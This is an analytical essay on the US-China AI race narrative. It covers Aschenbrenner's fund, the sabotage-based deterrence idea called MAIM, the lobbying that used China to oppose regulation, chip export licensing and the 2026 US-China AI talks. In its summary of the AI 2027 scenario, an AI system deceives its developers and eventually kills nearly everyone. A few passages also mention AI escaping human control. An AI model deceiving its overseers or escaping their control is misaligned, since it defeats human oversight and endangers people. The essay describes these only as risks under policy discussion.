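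Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, around the time he published the essay. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies that would gain from a rapid expansion of AI, such as chipmakers and power companies, and bet against those likely to lose. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman, and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year.

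The fund then grew much faster, and its assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026, CNBC reported in Son (2026), *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. It had borrowed heavily, and when chip shares fell that month, its lenders demanded more cash. The fund had to sell all its leveraged stock positions at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, and was left with about $10 billion. A day earlier CNBC had called it a $24 billion fund, in Faber (2026), *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*; the two figures may differ because one includes borrowed money. Hedgeweek reported a third-quarter loss of 65 per cent after fees in *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. By early August Aschenbrenner was investing again, with a $400 million bet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's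 AI fund lost most of its value*.

The losses are weak evidence of whether the essay was right, because Aschenbrenner could be correct about AI in 2030 and still lose most of his clients' money in 2026. Son reports leverage of up to 400 per cent. If that means four dollars of shares for every dollar of investors' money, a 25 per cent fall in the shares would wipe the investors out, even if the companies thrived for the next decade. According to Faber, four of the fund's largest holdings in the spring had fallen by more than 35 per cent in July alone.

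The fund matters more because it raises a question about his interests. Its investments would probably gain if governments and companies followed his advice to spend trillions on chips, data centres and electricity. Some AI safety researchers felt that he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Goldman that he was putting his money where his mouth was. Both descriptions fit. An investor loses money if his forecasts are wrong, so he has a stronger incentive to be accurate than most essayists do, but he also gains, at least for a while, if enough other people believe him.

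His views seem to predate the fund. He had complained about security while still at OpenAI, and he wrote that he had been discussing a government project with friends for a year before he published. But the fund gave him a strong reason not to abandon those views in public. Officials who consulted him after June 2024 were hearing from an investor as well as a former researcher.

### Deterrence by sabotage

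Schmidt had chaired the commission whose work contributed to the chip controls. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They rejected a Manhattan Project for AI. They thought its supporters wrongly assumed that China would do nothing while the United States built a weapon that could dominate it.

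They expected China to attack the project instead, and the United States to do the same to a Chinese one. They called the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Each government spies on the other's leading AI projects.
2. If a project seems close to producing superintelligence, the rival sabotages it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
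3. If that fails, the rival moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and in the last resort to missiles.
4. Knowing this, neither government makes an all-out attempt.

The three authors did not want AI development to stop. They also recommended protecting chip supplies, making more chips at home and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as racing, because each side would slow the other down without speeding itself up.

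The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because mutual assured destruction relied on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM mostly relies on making a rival's attempt to build superintelligence fail. Suppose a government values getting superintelligence first at 10 and puts resources worth 1 into the attempt. If a rival can stop it with probability *s*, and failure does no further harm, the attempt is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 1, which is negative only if *s* is above 90 per cent. If the rival's attack would also do other damage worth 10, the attempt is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 1 − 10*s*, which is negative if *s* is above 45 per cent. In this example, quiet hacking would have to be extremely reliable to deter the government. A threat of wider destruction could deter it with much less reliability, but would be far more dangerous to carry out.

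The first practical difficulty is seeing a rival's progress, since the decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the largest projects need enormous buildings, a great deal of power and hundreds of staff, all of which give spies ways to learn about them. Poor security at the laboratories also supports their argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

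Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice that the government secure the laboratories as soon as possible, because it works only while rivals can still penetrate them. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, governments could threaten only missile attacks, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

The trigger for an attack is also hard to define. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about the point at which AI systems do AI research and improve rapidly without people. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, and outsiders might not notice when the last human researchers stopped contributing much. One government could think it was well short of that point while the other was preparing to strike. Supporters of MAIM can answer that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades,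 and that some vagueness makes a careful government stop early. That answer works better for governments than for competing companies, each of which has a reason to go as close to the line as it can.

A missile attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war between nuclear powers. The threat of one would fail if leaders did not believe that a rival would go that far. If they did believe it, they might strike first in a crisis. To lower this danger, the paper proposes agreeing in advance on how each step of escalation would follow from the last, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection. Its authors deny that they are advocating attacks and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war.

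Neither the United States nor China had publicly adopted MAIM by the end of 2025. Both could already spy on and hack AI companies, so some mutual vulnerability arguably existed anyway. But deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat and take it seriously, so a secret plan to sabotage Chinese laboratories might slow their work but would not deter Beijing.

### Amodei's entente and "AI 2027"

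Amodei made his proposal in "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay about the benefits of AI. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries the chips and equipment they needed. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the coalition would use the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority", in Amodei's phrase, and to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei called this an entente, after the alliance of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

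*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats Amodei's argument as a version of Aschenbrenner's thesis that AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei put more weight on persuading countries to join a coalition and did not call for the government to take over the laboratories. He runs one of those laboratories, Anthropic, so he would have had an obvious interest in opposing a takeover. Limits on Chinese access to chips also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

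It is hard to find an American decision that can be attributed to Amodei's essay. The chip controls were already two years old when he published it, and the government later moved away from his advice by allowing sales of more powerful chips to China. As the head of a leading AI company, he could speak to officials whenever he liked, and the essay was probably the least important way he reached them.

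Among these essays, the best evidence that a senior official read one is for "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI systems begin to automate AI research in 2027. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and the race with China tightens. The company then finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, and a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and regain control, though a handful of people end up with enormous power.

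In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

His answer closely matches the reasoning of the characters who vote to carry on, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant as a warning. Vance may have reasoned this way long before he read the scenario, and he admitted he was unsure. Still, an official at the highest level confirmed that he had read it, and no visible change of policy followed. The case also shows how little control authors have over what an official takes from a text. The scenario described both a rival that might catch up and a machine that might escape control, and Vance's answer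 focused on the rival.

### Do such essays create the race they predict?

Critics of these texts argue that the texts help bring about what they describe. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses securitisation theory to argue that Aschenbrenner, by presenting AGI as a matter of national survival, encouraged a response led by the security services and made a pause seem unthinkable. It also argues that he is inconsistent, because he is very pessimistic about international cooperation but optimistic that a race for AGI would not lead to nuclear war.

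The stag hunt in the first section shows how essays alone could start a race. With those payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose American and Chinese officials both put that likelihood at 60 per cent, then read essays from the other country calling for a race and lower their estimates to 40 per cent. Racing is now the better choice for both, even though neither has built anything new or changed its goals. In a prisoner's dilemma the same essays would make no difference, because each side would race whatever it expected the other to do.

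The usual reply, that the essays only describe existing incentives, assumes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner makes a better version of this argument. He expected Chinese leaders to recognize the importance of AI from developments they could see without reading an American essay, such as AI companies worth trillions of dollars and software that did the work of engineers.

Although foreign governments can see from stock prices that AI is powerful, they cannot learn from them what the United States plans to do with it. A congressional commission that recommends "racing to and acquiring" AGI gives them information about American intentions. An essay by a private citizen is much weaker evidence of those intentions, and a sensible analyst in Beijing would discount it unless officials began to repeat it.

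Hendrycks and his co-authors also rely on the claim that MAIM describes a real situation, but they are inconsistent about whether that situation exists yet. In the paper's abstract, they say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, while in their reply about attacks they call it a dynamic that "may soon exist". Cold War strategists, by contrast, were interpreting weapons that both sides had already built. A government that had never thought of sabotaging a rival's AI project could get the idea from this paper, though it might equally conclude that its own bid for dominance would fail and abandon the attempt.

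A prediction can also discourage what it describes, as "AI 2027" was presumably meant to do. Washington has so far not done most of what Aschenbrenner said it would, which is evidence against the idea that his essay made its own predictions come true. The charge of self-fulfilling prediction is more serious in China's case, because he thought China had not yet started to race when he wrote. Testing it would take evidence of how Chinese officials read these texts and whether they changed their plans as a result, and specialists still disagree about what the original plans were.

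## The race with China as an argument against AI regulation, 2017 to 2026

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from July 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles responded quickly, according to Transformer. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as important as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the American government. He told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed the money to compete. According to the *New Yorker*, which reported the claim, one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

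No such Chinese project has come to light. The congressional commission that proposed an American AGI programme in 2024 cited no Chinese one in its analysis. Microsoft and other investors eventually gave OpenAI the billions it had sought.

Companies soon began using the argument for a more modest purpose, to persuade the government not to regulate them. Congress can grant that request by doing nothing, and most bills to regulate technology fail anyway, so the argument's influence is hard to measure.

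### What the companies asked for

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had tried to court the Chinese government two years earlier, warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules.

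Companies that sold AI to the armed forces cited the same threat when asking for more spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The increase fell well short of the fivefold rise that Eric Schmidt's commission had recommended, and the armed forces had their own reasons to want AI.

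In 2024 opponents used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The assembly passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly on the grounds that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. Start-ups, academics and members of Congress had also lobbied him with objections unrelated to China, so the veto is poor evidence that the race argument worked.

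Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Six weeks later he co-wrote the paper on deterrence by sabotage, which warned that trying to win outright would provoke an attack. A reader could reconcile the two, since the paper also favoured a strong American industry, but the advertisement did not mention the risk of provoking an attack.

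In March 2025 OpenAI sent the new administration its suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the document mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI used the China argument even for the copyright change, which it would have wanted without any Chinese competitors because authors and newspapers were already suing it over its training data. Chinese developers may well train on American books without permission, though, and this may help them.

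Companies also paid to put the argument in front of voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state AI laws would help China surge ahead. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

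*When the Chips are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the main study of this lobbying. It traces how companies used the race narrative over time and finds that they mainly used it to argue for three things: export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the study and pairs public statements with the speakers' contracts, investments and government posts. The article identifies one cluster of companies, foundations and think tanks around Biden's White House and a different one around Trump's.

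Comparing people's statements with their interests is a good way to identify who promoted the China argument. It is much weaker evidence of whether they were sincere, because people often believe arguments that suit them, and it cannot show that any official would have decided differently without the argument. Invoking China has had mixed results, although Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

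### DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. R1 was competitive with the best American models and seemed to have needed far less computing power. David Sacks, the investor Trump had chosen to run White House AI policy, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

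China was regulating its own developers. When DeepSeek built R1, Chinese regulators expected developers to test each model's political safety with thousands of questions. Those tests protect the Communist Party more than the public, but they take time and money, and they did not stop DeepSeek from building R1.

Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". Sputnik was a real achievement that led many Americans to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles. R1 was also a real achievement, but it did not show that China could do without American technology. As *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out, DeepSeek relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 export limits.

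*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after the release, using American government texts, Chinese state media, and posts on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The groups gave the same Nvidia chips very different meanings.

| | Officials and state media | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason to worry about Nvidia's share price |
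| China | A blockade that failed | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software |

A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether banned chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, argued on its website that DeepSeek had destroyed the "illusion" that export controls could hold China back. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres and power plants, and neither government concluded that computing power mattered less than it had thought.

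Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about a race are used to justify spending and restrictions, and the results are then treated as proof of the race. American officials limit the chips China can buy, DeepSeek does well with the limited chips, and its success is used to justify tighter limits. If DeepSeek had failed, officials could have said the limits were working, so either outcome could be used to support the policy. Team B's reasoning about Soviet submarine detection had the same flaw.

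Liu and Widder go too far in concluding that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Their comparison shows that officials fitted one event to policies they already had, but competitors in a real race could also disagree about who was ahead and why. People who discuss language models on Reddit and Zhihu are also unrepresentative of either public, as Liu and Widder acknowledge by calling them tech enthusiasts.

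### How the AI Action Plan redefined winning

Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, declaring in the first line that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, particularly the Pentagon. OpenAI had asked for several of these measures, but many other companies had too, so the overlap does not show whose request influenced the plan.

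The larger change was in what the government meant by winning. Several of Biden's officials had come to fear that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack" of chips, data centres and models. Trump's administration was not united on this. Jacob Helberg, who had warned in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state.

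The new definition reverses the case for chip controls, as a made-up example shows. Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips and Huawei can make only 300,000. The United States can either refuse to sell any or supply the other 700,000.

| | No American sales | 700,000 American chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available in China | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| American share of Chinese purchases | 0% | 70% |
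| Chips Huawei sells | 300,000 | 300,000 |

An official who wants to reach AGI first will focus on the top row, where the sale more than triples the rival's computing power, while one who wants the world to use American technology will focus on the middle row and count the sale as a victory. Both can say they are trying to win the AI race, and either could change position on the sale without learning anything new about China.

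The bottom row weakens the case for selling American chips to China. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to encourage China to make its own. But if Huawei sells every chip it can make, American chips add to China's supply without replacing any of Huawei's. Sacks's argument becomes stronger once Huawei can make more, because Chinese developers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips might not want to switch.

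Khan's 2021 proposal to keep China dependent on imported chips was a more careful version of this argument, with limits on chipmaking equipment and military buyers. Sacks's version had more powerful supporters. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America won by sharing its technology, while Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors need those chips, kept asking for tighter controls. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change in policy partly to American technology companies that could no longer increase their profits under the controls and wanted foreign customers.

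### Chip sales from December 2025

Trump applied the new definition in December 2025, when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), he did so after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. From January 2026 officials reviewed applications individually. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and on their way to China they had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. The government therefore earned money from each sale and had a financial interest in approving more.

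In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential licensing records. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that suppliers asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and that officials approved 879,000. Nvidia would supply almost 580,000 of these and its American competitor AMD the rest, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). The buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips) and Alibaba (75,000). The Pentagon lists both as companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, the kind of customer Khan had wanted to exclude.

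Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". China's government restricted imports of the H200 because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. By November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

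Sacks saw China's dependence on American chips as an advantage for the United States, and his argument assumed that China would accept that dependence if the United States offered to sell the chips. China's government considered it a danger and limited its companies' purchases, even though they were short of chips.

Congress then began to move the other way, toward limits on chip exports. On 12 November Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Members of Congress already had several bills on chip exports, and The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, on a "developing consensus" for limits. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as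 Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on access to advanced computing overseas.

By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the most important would ban sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200, which officials could still license. The other two bills would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment and require companies to track where their chips go. Congress had not yet passed the package. Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump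 would have to sign almost anything in a defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

This is a clear example of Kingdon's policy window. A personal scandal made existing proposals much easier to pass, although it revealed nothing new about how much an H200 helps a Chinese laboratory. Supporters of the proposals also used the race frame. Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

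### Is China racing to build AGI?

The Chinese government's public plans give little support to the idea of a state race for AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, with economic growth and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without favouring any particular path. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Turbov (2026) similarly finds that Beijing measures leadership by how deeply AI enters public services and industry, while Washington looks at computing power, market value and benchmark scores.

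China's spending fits these plans. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government would probably have to gather the country's computing power in one place for a serious AGI project of its own, and it has not done so. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute devoted to AGI, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think AGI will need a body that acts in the physical world.

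There is a reasonable case on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is now the company's primary objective. Chinese companies' low spending may reflect limits on what they can buy more than a lack of interest. Requests to ship 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that they would train much larger models if they could. A government could also keep a crash programme out of its published plans, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project in 1942.

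However, such secrecy usually leaves some traces. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought they were close to a decisive weapon.

The chips in Hong Kong are the strongest evidence. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 600,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, in about five days. No company could easily link that many chips, but even a tenth of them would be a major resource. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would have wanted the chips in use immediately. China's government preferred to protect its own chipmakers, which makes sense if it expects a long competition in which American supplies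 could stop at any time.

Chinese companies can stay close behind American ones by copying published methods and competing for customers, so the gap between the two countries' models does not settle whether China has a state plan to reach AGI first. In 2024, industry figures in both countries estimated the gap at one or two years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the difference in measured performance fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, though models with similar scores can differ more on difficult work. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

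Chinese companies are therefore competing to build more capable AI, and some hope to reach AGI, but there is no good public evidence that the state has joined a race for it. This could change, partly because of what Americans say. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant said that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a phrase written for Americans can weaken the people in China whom American safety advocates most need.

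### "Regulate and lose"

The argument against regulation is that safety rules slow developers down, China will not slow down, and the country that falls behind will be less secure. On this view, rules meant to protect Americans leave them in more danger. Vice President JD Vance gave a milder version in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off".

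Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He leaves aside whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if it were. He thinks it would do so only under three assumptions:

1. A lead lasts long enough to be useful.
2. Removing rules makes developers substantially faster.
3. The extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

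He disputes the idea of a lasting lead by pointing to how quickly the gap between American and Chinese models has closed. On speed, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their legal liability, and he cites research that has generally found environmental regulation to have small effects on competitiveness. On security, he argues that unregulated AI would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then make biological weapons easier to produce, and eventually lead to systems that nobody can control. American models pose these dangers too, so winning the race would not remove them.

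Abiri's point about security is the strongest of the three. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is dangerous to Americans wherever its developer is based. The evidence on speed is weaker. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but this overlooks subsidies, cheaper batteries and many other factors. Carmakers can also absorb a year's delay more easily than AI developers, whose products become outdated within months.

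The disappearing US lead can be used to argue for or against regulation. Opponents of regulation would say that if the two countries are nearly level, any delay could put China ahead. Abiri would have to answer that a lead of a few months matters little if nobody can keep it. That answer is persuasive if AI spreads like ordinary software. It fails if AI speeds up AI research so much that a short lead grows, as Aschenbrenner and others expect. This dispute therefore depends on the same forecast as the dispute over racing.

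Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former policy fellow with a Democratic-led Senate committee, thought it reasonable for the government to test the most capable models before release. But she told Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, that testing could come at a "very large cost to innovation and speed of development" if it took too long.

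How far a rule would set developers back in a race with China depends on what it delays. If every model must wait three months for a government review, each comes out three months late, but the delay does not grow, because the developer can train the next model in the meantime. A rule that made research itself 10 per cent slower would put the developer three months behind after two and a half years and six months behind after five. During a review before release, the developer can also use its newest model internally, where it could help with AI research. The review does delay revenue, which developers need to pay for the next model. Opponents of regulation rarely distinguish between these kinds of delay, although a three-month wait for customers is a much smaller concession to China than a permanent slowdown in research.

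### The postponed executive order of May 2026

In the spring of 2026 the White House prepared an order for a review of this kind. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company limited its release. In April the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to warn them about it. Under the draft order, companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release, according to The Decoder. At least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated their support, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had used the race with China to justify every item on its list a year earlier, so a company could make that argument and still support some oversight.

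Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Trump gave the race with China as his reason for stopping a safety measure on the day he stopped it, which is better evidence of the frame's influence than anything in the fight over SB 1047. But there are several other explanations for his decision. Semafor reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had help from sympathetic officials in persuading the administration to drop the order. Musk denied this and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, according to PYMNTS's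 *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold* (2026). A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov mentioned that several chief executives could not attend the signing ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

Most of these explanations are compatible. The callers reportedly warned that the review would slow AI development, and Trump may have found the warning about China convincing because he already disliked regulation. If so, the China argument gave him a public reason for a decision he was inclined to make. Kuklick describes the role of the Cold War strategists in the same way.

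On 2 June, twelve days after the postponement, Trump signed an order that also set up voluntary federal oversight and that Tech Policy Press describes as nearly identical to the May draft. If that draft threatened the American lead, the June order presumably did too. Either Trump had changed his mind about the risk from China in those twelve days, or that risk had never been his main objection.

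## The White House and the US-China dialogue on AI in 2026

Less than a week before he called off the signing of the safety order in May 2026, Trump agreed in Beijing to hold government talks with China about AI. China was his reason for delaying the order, though he had just agreed to work with it on another safety measure. By late November, the two governments had a dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions.

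These steps rest on a framework of shared danger, under which the two countries should cooperate on AI risks that threaten both, whichever is ahead, and compete on everything else. Such risks include criminals using AI to break into banks and a system escaping human control. When Vice President Vance talked about pausing AI in 2025, he worried mainly that China might carry on. A year later, official texts included the idea of shared danger, though none of them limits what a company may build.

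### From Claude Mythos to the Beijing summit

The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, when they held talks in Geneva. In April 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network that the institute uses for tests. That month Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks about the model.

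Bessent's concern for the banks also gave him a reason to talk to China. Leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and their best models are only months behind the American ones. Criminals might soon be able to use free Chinese models to do what Mythos could do in April, and American safeguards would not stop them. This reasoning is an inference, but it fits Bessent's statement that the planned talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, as reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China.

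Experts also travelled to China in April for unofficial talks, known as Track 2 meetings. These let specialists try out ideas that officials are not ready to propose. The trip may have helped prepare for the presidents' meeting a month later, but the experts may equally have gone because they knew the meeting was coming.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. He thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, however, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead an American delegation in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The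 report relied on five anonymous sources, according to Quartz (2026).

The two sides wanted to discuss different things. Bessent talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which would probably restrict Chinese companies most, because they release their models freely. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wanted both countries to "check brakes before setting off", which would probably disadvantage the leading country more.

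### Bessent's argument for talking

Bessent argued that the United States could hold these talks because it was ahead. A country that is behind has reason to fear that talks will make its disadvantage permanent, and its rival may see an offer to talk as a plea for time. The leader takes less risk in discussing safety, and the other side has more reason to listen. The argument also made the talks easier to defend inside an administration committed to winning, since on this view the American lead made cooperation possible.

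According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the same talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. The partnerships cannot be why the talks began, because the presidents had agreed to hold them two months before the conference. But with these competing explanations, each government could present the talks at home as a sign that it was winning.

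Recent history doesn't support Bessent's argument very well. In 2024, when industry figures put the American lead at one or two years, the Geneva meeting achieved almost nothing. By 2026 the lead had shrunk to months, and the talks went better. This looks more like arms control around 1970, when the Soviet Union became willing to sign an agreement once it had caught up. But two rounds of talks are too few to settle the question, and other things had also changed by 2026, including the models' abilities and China's view of the risks.

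If, as Bessent argues, the American lead makes talks possible, then anything that reduces the lead threatens the talks. That could include a safety measure that slows American companies. A government that reasons this way could discuss the dangers of AI indefinitely and never find a good time to hold back.

### What Chinese specialists proposed

Some Chinese specialists had called for talks before Mythos became public. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for official talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The newsletter summarises more detailed proposals that others published around the May summit, none of which was government policy.

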